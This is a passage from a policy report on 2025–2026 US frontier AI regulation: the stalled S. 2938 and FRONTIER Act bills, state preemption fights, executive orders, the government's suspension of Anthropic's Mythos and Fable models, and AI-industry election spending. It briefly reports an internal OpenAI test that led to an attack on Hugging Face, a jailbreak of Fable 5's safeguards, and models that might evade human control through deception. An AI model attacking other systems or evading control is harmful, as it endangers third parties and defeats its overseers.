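The bill's text only partly supports Ball's description. It contains no safety criteria that a model must meet, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* refers to such criteria and Reason describes the process as government "testing and approval". A company that took part and handed over everything the secretary asked for could release a model even if the tests showed it was dangerous, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden that release.

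Ball's concern is stronger when applied to delay. The bill does not define participation or give the department a deadline for finishing its tests, so a hostile or slow secretary could hold up a release by repeatedly asking for material. *S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a post on the security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, similarly concludes that the department would have no direct regulatory power, but that mandatory disclosure with heavy fines would amount to regulation in practice. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding, which would make delays more likely. A deadline for testing would answer much of this objection without weakening the bill.

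MIRI mainly criticizes the bill for not requiring disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. The criticism is mostly right. The definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run, so the secretary might be able to request information early, but no company would have to notify the department unprompted. The ban applies only to access from outside the company, so it would not have stopped the internal OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

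MIRI also wants the permanent plan to cover superintelligence developed in other countries, which American law can influence only indirectly.

### Where S. 2938 stopped

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it. Neither of them sits on that committee. Its chair is Cruz, who had introduced his own bill earlier that September to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. He had also blocked Hawley and Blumenthal's Section 230 bill in 2023. Cruz therefore had little reason to schedule a markup for a bill with mandatory testing and daily fines.

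Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became the second cosponsor on March 19, 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a legislation-tracking site. Because she sits on the Commerce Committee and chairs a subcommittee, the bill might now have enough influence behind it to get a hearing, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), though industry opposition could still stop it. But Blackburn was in a long dispute with Cruz over AI regulation. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he blocked her bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes.

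As of June 2026, Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members to cosponsor the bill, which had not advanced since its referral (Legisletter's *S. 2938*). None of the remaining sponsors of the 2024 bill had joined, although Moran sits on the committee and both bills would have the government examine frontier models before release. This suggests that senators who agree on the danger may still not support one another's bills. The two bills assigned that work to different departments, and S. 2938 also covered subjects the 2024 group had avoided, such as jobs and nationalization.

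S. 2938 also lacks a companion bill in the House, where the leading proposal, the Obernolte–Trahan bill, would give oversight to the Commerce Department. Even if the Senate passed S. 2938, House members would still have to introduce or take up the measure and get it through committee.

The attack on Hugging Face and public warnings from AI company employees drew new attention to the bill in September 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Thune could have tried to bring the bill to the floor without waiting for Cruz, but it would probably have needed 60 votes, and Thune was negotiating a different bill.

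On September 30 Hawley held a hearing on AI agents that hack other systems, in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. The subcommittee has no control over S. 2938, but Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for the bill. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, saw a growing understanding that voluntary commitments were not enough. But most of Hawley's Republican colleagues stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). By then Hawley was promoting another bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design.

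Like the Obernolte–Trahan bill, S. 2938 will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (December 4, 2026) reported renewed Democratic interest in the subject, but any new bill will almost certainly have to wait for the next Congress.

### The negotiations between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

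The bill Thune was negotiating with Cruz and Klobuchar had an advantage that S. 2938 lacked, because Thune controlled the floor and Cruz controlled the committee. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered it the most likely route to legislation that year.

*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a draft that went further than S. 2938 by giving developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and letting the government block the release of models it considered unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological or nuclear weapons. All these terms were still under negotiation.

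The limits on state laws made it harder to win over people who wanted strong federal rules. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders to set mandatory federal standards, require independent audits and let states continue to go further. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, which is close to the central idea of S. 2938, but she issued her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

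By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated. He told Everett and Gold that any markup would have to take place in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Senators who tried to bypass committee had no more success. In the same week, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The Senate did pass two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

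### The 99–1 vote

The ban on state AI laws began in the House, which passed it in May 2025 as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. For ten years, it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that specifically regulate AI, with no federal rules in their place. It would have covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act, neither of which had yet become law.

Republican leaders were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain bills by a simple majority. Provisions in such a bill must directly affect federal spending or revenue. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new federal funding for AI infrastructure and broadband.

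Opponents of the ban had very different reasons, and few were thinking mainly about catastrophic risk. Democrats wanted to keep state consumer protections. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general objected to losing state powers. Hawley and child-safety groups also opposed the ban, and Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law that stops people from using AI to copy musicians' voices.

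Cruz tried to divide them by agreeing with Blackburn on June 29 to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and artists' voices. But the exemptions did not apply to laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics warned that this condition could cancel most of the exemptions' effect. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the ban.

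The Senate adopted the amendment early on July 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it, and even Cruz voted in favor. Two days later, the House passed the Senate's version of the wider bill, which did not include the ban.

The margin exaggerates how many senators had firmly opposed the ban. Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 Democrats and allied independents needed four Republicans to reach a majority. Many Republicans had probably been willing to pass the ban as part of the larger bill. Once Blackburn left the deal and the ban looked likely to lose, other Republicans had little reason to defend an unpopular provision.

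The coalition also had much less to agree on than the sponsors of a new law. Its members only had to prefer existing state laws to a ban, so Blackburn did not need to share a California Democrat's view of frontier models. To pass S. 2938, senators would have to agree on which companies to cover, which department should test their models, how much information it could demand and how heavily to fine violations. They would also need 60 votes, whereas the amendment needed a simple majority, and then the support of the House and a president who opposes new AI rules.

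Blocking a change in the law is easier than passing one, which usually favors established interests. In July 2025 this helped critics of the technology industry, because the industry's allies were the ones trying to change the law. The critics no longer had that advantage when they asked Congress to impose new duties on developers.

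## The Obernolte–Trahan bill in the US House

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to get a bill through Congress that would impose federal safety duties on frontier AI developers. To gain support from opponents of state AI laws, the bill would also take away part of the states' power over those developers.

Obernolte had supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws, a provision the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept some form of preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model moved her to join him.

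### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, to get comments before introducing a bill. They were joined by Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

Much of the draft was about schools, jobs and research. Its rules for frontier models followed California's SB 53 closely but added a federal regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, would receive up to $100 million a year and the power to make rules. It would also license "independent verification organizations" to carry out twice-yearly checks on every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

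In return, the bill would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how companies sell AI systems and how people use them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office acknowledged that the bill would block a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Her office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", but did not explain how that differed from preemption.

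The line between development and use is hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* expected that a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would survive more easily than one that forces changes in a model's training.

### Reactions to the draft

Most of the criticism focused on preemption, but many technology companies wanted a single national rule. The trade group NetChoice instead warned that the audits and data-sharing requirements could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

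Under the draft, workers would receive 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants still called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry and answered with a "hard no".

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. Their commission on AI later said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Some Republicans disliked it too, and Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

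Illinois legislators passed SB 315 a week before the draft appeared. The draft's twice-yearly checks might have been strict enough for Illinois to accept in place of its own audits, but the preemption would have applied either way. The preemption would also have stopped legislators from strengthening the state laws they had written, as several hoped to do.

Safety organizations opposed preemption but disagreed about the federal duties. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. His group had started running advertisements against it in Trahan's home state before the draft came out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and supported outside verification, but he did not think the draft justified taking power from the states.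 J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that without enough federal staff to enforce them, the duties would be "just words on paper".

### Bullock's case for fixing the draft

Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, thought the draft contained the best publicly proposed federal framework for frontier AI, but he concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

Bullock's case for the framework rests mainly on the federal government's capacity to regulate. Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its auditor, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licenses of those that fell short. It could also require more informative safety frameworks than California does under SB 53, which xAI complies with by publishing one he considers cursory. He wants the government to start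 building expertise now because it cannot do so in the middle of an emergency.

Bullock objected to how much state law the draft would remove. Courts would probably consider what a state law does, not just how the state describes it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state law on the use of chatbots might be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock was even more worried about laws that states had not yet written. AI could become much more dangerous during the three years of preemption, and states had so far passed AI laws far more easily than Congress.

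Bullock would have accepted what he called "one-to-one" preemption, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports replaced only state rules on the same subjects. This is a sensible test for any such bargain because it compares what the public gains and loses on each subject. But it assumes the federal rules will work, and Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

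### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the same six members responded to their critics by introducing a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the draft. Peters said he had supported the draft so that experts and advocates could help improve it, and that "that process worked" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Subramanyam conceded that the new bill was imperfect but wanted one that could pass in the current Congress.

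| Feature | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Those specifically regulating model development | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
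| Outside checks | Licensed verifier for all large developers | Yearly audit for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for very large ones |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who report violations of federal AI law | None |
| Regulator | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below:

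- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model and notify the under secretary of critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, hire an auditor every year and report on the risks of using their models internally.
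- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A licensed verifier must assess them continuously and report at least every six months.

The second tier depends mostly on spending, so it would cover a company that trains expensive models but earns little. The revenue thresholds in the state laws can miss such a company. The compute threshold is less flexible because the under secretary may raise it but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

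The under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 leaves largely to the companies. The verifier would then judge whether, given a very large developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could be hard to apply because the bill does not explain how to compare the two. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could argue that the benefits justify a considerable chance of disaster.

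The bill also leaves unclear what happens if a verifier finds the precautions inadequate. Bullock had criticized the draft on this point, and the new bill only partly fixes the problem. The company must say within 14 days how it will respond, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the response is enough. The text does not plainly require the company to follow the verifier's advice. But if the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer the case to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model.

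A company that defied a suspension could face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The secretary would have to justify a provisional suspension at a hearing if the company asked for one. The bill would also prevent any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. After the administration used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw a model, Bullock had wanted Congress to replace such improvised action.

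The FRONTIER Act omits the draft's $100 million a year for CAISI, and its registration fees would cover only the cost of the register. Branch's warning about staff therefore applies even more strongly to this bill.

### What one large developer would owe

Suppose the bill became law on March 1, 2027. A company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and over the previous three years it has earned $900 million and spent $4 billion on AI. Under the bill, it would be a large frontier developer but not a very large one.

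From the start, the company would have to publish a report whenever it released a new frontier model or substantially changed an old one. The report would cover the model's intended uses and the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, including their results. By March 1, 2028, the company would also have to publish its safety framework, register, pay a fee and hire an independent auditor. Within 30 days of receiving each audit report, it would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Every three months, it would normally send the under secretary a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models.

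Suppose that at noon on Monday, June 5, 2028, the company learns that someone has stolen the model's weights. It must report the theft by noon on Thursday. If it reports ten days late, the fine could reach $10 million, because each day counts as a separate violation. In California, the theft alone would not require a report.

The bill also treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, whether or not it hurts anyone. So it would probably have required OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face, which California officials thought fell outside SB 53. Houchin cited the incident when the sponsors introduced the bill.

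### The preemption that remains

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act preempts state law only in the three areas in the table above. This is close to Bullock's one-to-one exchange and much narrower than the draft. California's training-data law would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably survive too, because they are not among the three areas.

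The wording may let states go further than they have. A state ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, is not clearly a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. The bill does not expressly forbid such a ban, though a court might still strike it down for conflicting with the federal system.

It is also unclear whether the bill would block existing state duties, because it covers only "new substantive obligations". Read literally, this might leave in place duties that states imposed before the bill passed, but companies would certainly cite the statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that the clause targets the existing frontier laws.

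Two features make the exchange worse for the states. The preemption has no end date, so Bullock's concern about locking in the rules of 2026 applies more strongly in these three areas than it did under the draft. The bill also sets no separate start date for the preemption, so state rules could lapse as soon as it became law, up to a year before large developers had to publish federal frameworks or hire auditors. Congress could fix both problems by adding an expiry date and keeping state laws in force until the federal duties began.

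### Committee and the new majority

The House Energy and Commerce Committee began its summer markup on July 20 (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *Markup of 29 Bills, Full Committee*, 2026). The sponsors introduced H.R. 9925 three days later, too late for that session. The House referred the bill to that committee and to the Science Committee. Subramanyam pressed for a markup in September and for new language on keeping models contained during tests (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

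Even committee approval would not have guaranteed a vote. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. H.R. 9925 still seems to be in committee and will almost certainly lapse with the current Congress.

Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Committee chairs come from the majority party, so Democrats will decide whether a new version of the bill gets a hearing. Obernolte will lose his Science subcommittee chair. Trahan will be in the majority, but many of her colleagues see less need for the concession she made. In April, Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* predicted that a Democratic House would prefer a federal minimum that left stronger state laws in place.

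Such a bill would still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favor lighter rules. The threat could also bring preemption back as a condition of a deal. A new version of the bill may therefore have a better chance than the bill's record suggests, particularly if Democrats insist on an expiry date. There may not be much time. Leicht argues in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that the best opportunity to pass AI legislation comes between the midterms and the next round of primaries.

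### Whether the sponsors are champions

Carson's objection suggests one reason not to call Obernolte and Trahan champions. Three states have passed frontier AI laws, while Congress has passed none. Giving up working state laws for a federal agency that may be underfunded or run by skeptics could leave the public less safe. Obernolte's support for the 2025 ban, which included no federal safety rules, makes this concern reasonable.

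The case for Obernolte and Trahan is that they wrote duties stronger than those in any of the three state laws, including licensed verification and the power to suspend a model, and that these duties would protect people in all 50 states. A federal bill needs some Republican support to pass, and many Republicans want limits on state law in exchange. A legislator who refuses every such trade may keep the state laws but get no federal law.

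Both sponsors are champions in the sense that they wrote and tried to pass a measure on catastrophic risk, whether or not the bargain is a good one. Proposing a ban on state laws would not be enough by itself, so Obernolte became a champion only with the June draft.

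## Presidents and agencies in Washington

While bills on frontier AI stalled in Congress, Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump acted without it. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but in 2026 his administration went further than Biden's had by forcing a company to take two commercial models offline for almost three weeks.

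### Biden's order

Most of Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) concerned subjects such as discrimination, jobs and privacy. Section 4.2 dealt with models that could make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. No general-purpose model known at the time had reached 10^26. Developers had to tell the department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in just under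 12 days.

Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defense. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, criticized this use of the law. The order also called for rules requiring cloud companies to identify and report certain foreign customers. Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75* that he was using his emergency powers over foreign transactions for those rules. The order did not let officials stop a company from releasing a model.

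Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, led the work on Biden's executive order on AI, and Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, helped shape it. Because neither was an elected official or a cabinet member, the clearest champions were Biden and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department was to receive the reports required by the order.

Raimondo also set up the US AI Safety Institute, which she announced on the first day of the Bletchley summit. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. Like its British counterpart, it depended on developers' cooperation. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered models for testing before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank.

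### Repeal and a new mission

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, as part of a list of revocations that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies as Executive Order 14148. Raimondo's department had proposed detailed rules on developers' reports and cloud customers but had finalized neither. Final rules would have been somewhat harder to remove, because an agency usually has to propose a repeal, take public comments and give reasons that a court will accept. SB 53 and several later frontier AI measures kept the order's main threshold.

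In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist burdensome foreign rules. CAISI therefore kept much of its work on catastrophic risk. Lutnick did not need Congress's consent to change the mission because no law had established the institute.

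Trump's order of December 11, 2025, targeted state AI laws. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that some of these laws regulated business outside the state and that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. He created the task force to sue states, threatened their broadband funds, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override state ones. He also wanted his advisers to draft a law for Congress. The order did not repeal any state laws, and Illinois enacted its frontier law less than seven months later.

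### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, attributes the administration's change of course to Mythos and a rival OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, because both could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

Trump was going to sign an order on such models in May but called off the ceremony after technology executives had already gathered at the White House, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days to examine a model, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported. The order he signed on June 2, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), allows up to 30 days. It sets out a voluntary process:

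1. Agencies develop classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
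4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early.

Trump's order explicitly creates no mandatory license or permit. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considered it a good foundation for regulation but objected that companies could ignore it. The order is also narrower than Biden's reporting duty, because its tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

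### Two models withdrawn

Ten days later the administration imposed a mandatory restriction. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a license. The company had launched Fable 5, a version for general use, three days earlier. Because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

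The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry, but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

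The Commerce Department relied on an untested legal basis, citing a 2018 law that allows interim export controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule meant to keep products from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreigner in the world. In three earlier opinions, the department had treated remote use of software as not covered by export law, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access.

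An article in Just Security had argued that courts would immediately stop any permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. The June letter did cite a statute, and Anthropic complied before any court could decide whether the statute applied. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but only afterward.

Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Users regained access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

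### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news" but complied, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The White House finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and briefed selected companies on it but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people at the briefings, that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state of the art". Models that anyone can download are exempt, including the leading Chinese ones. This is a large gap because such releases cannot be undone.

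Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune reported. The government also became less open about its tests. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on advanced models, according to ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*.

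The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for the text of the Trump administration's AI testing framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

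Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the refusal letter of October 30. Officials had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all, citing national security and commercial confidentiality among other grounds. One record was the seven-page framework itself, and 28 were messages to AI companies naming the partners who could get early access to a model.

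Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published list of the government's cyber tests could help a company train a model to pass them, and hackers would know from a list of partners whom to target for early access. But the government could publish the procedure, the legal authority and a way to appeal without revealing either list.

### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In his fullest argument, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step amounted to licensing, but says officials now influence the standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can use it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 just after the government shut down a competitor's products. Conner also wrote about the subject for Lawfare in October (*The Many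 Open Questions*), when outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

Lutnick's description supports Conner. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The withheld messages date from June 25 to September 17, which also suggests that officials kept clearing partners well after GPT-5.6. Still, a real licensing law would require every developer to apply, set criteria for the government's decision and let a rejected company appeal. The present arrangement does none of this, and a company that declined to take part would break no published rule, though it would risk a letter like Anthropic's.

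| Measure | Legal basis | Effect on developers | How it ended or could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, October 2023 | Defense Production Act | Had to report on their largest models | Trump revoked it after less than 15 months |
| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Commerce Department's existing powers | Could offer models for testing | Lutnick changed its name and mission |
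| Export-control letter, June 2026 | Export law, in a new interpretation | Anthropic needed a license for foreign users | Lutnick lifted it after 18 days |
| Early-access framework, August 2026 | Not published | Can offer models for review | A president can withdraw it at any time |

### The talks with Xi Jinping

Trump also discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

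After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. These may be more useful than the leaders' remarks, because officials can use them without first agreeing on what "guardrails" means. But an informal understanding between two presidents is even easier to abandon than an executive order, because no one has to formally revoke it.

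### Whether officials who act late are allies

Trump's June order arguably makes him a champion because it addresses AI-enabled cyberattacks. Under the political mediation model, he and Lutnick are also allies if advocates can expect their help with the next decision. Before April 2026, the evidence suggested they could not, since the two men had repealed Biden's order, complained about safety rules and threatened to sue states that passed their own.

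Acting after an event does not by itself disqualify these officials as champions. Biden had made no commitment on frontier models before ChatGPT appeared either, and Conner accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos. But relying on officials who only react is risky, because the next danger may be of a different kind or may leave no time to respond.

Officials' actions are better evidence of sympathy for AI catastrophic-risk policy when the officials have something to lose by them. One test is whether they restrict companies they like as well as those they dislike. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it was hard to tell whether the June letter was about safety or an attempt to crush the company. The limits on GPT-5.6 count against the second explanation,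 because OpenAI had recently signed a contract with the Defense Department. But OpenAI was delayed by only 12 days and never had to withdraw a model.

Sympathetic officials would probably also address dangers beyond the one that first alarmed them. The White House completed its framework after July's attack on Hugging Face, but according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website, what had leaked did not seem to address many of the main AI safety concerns. The text is still secret, so nobody outside the process can check this.

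The strongest evidence would be support for a law that limits the administration's own discretion and binds its successors, but there is little sign of that so far. Marcus pointed out in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (September 2026) that Trump was loudly opposing AI regulation while his officials were deciding which models companies could release. If the next Congress passes a bill requiring tests before release, Trump will have to sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature.

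## Election spending for and against champions

Two networks of political groups spent heavily to influence the November 2026 midterm elections, which settled who will vote on AI bills in the next Congress. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, tried to keep Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, out of the House. Public First, which wants stronger rules, supported Bores and later Scott Wiener. Both networks were trying to change what a politician can expect to gain or lose by writing a frontier AI law. In the political mediation model, threatening officials with defeat is assertive action, which these networks took using money and the Townsend Plan took using votes.

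### The two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025, and Public First followed a few months later to counter its influence. Both work mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Each has one super PAC for Democratic races and another for Republican ones.

Leading the Future's money comes largely from technology investors and executives. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks federal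 disclosure rules.

The network says it wants a national framework for AI, a phrase NOTUS calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, has openly opposed state regulation, according to Common Dreams.

Public First's donors include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has given at least $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it goes toward elections. The gift may still free other donors' money for campaign advertising.

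Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Fairshake built up a huge reserve in 2024, used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. A group with such a reserve does not have to attack every opponent, because if one expensive attack succeeds, other politicians know the group could do the same to them.

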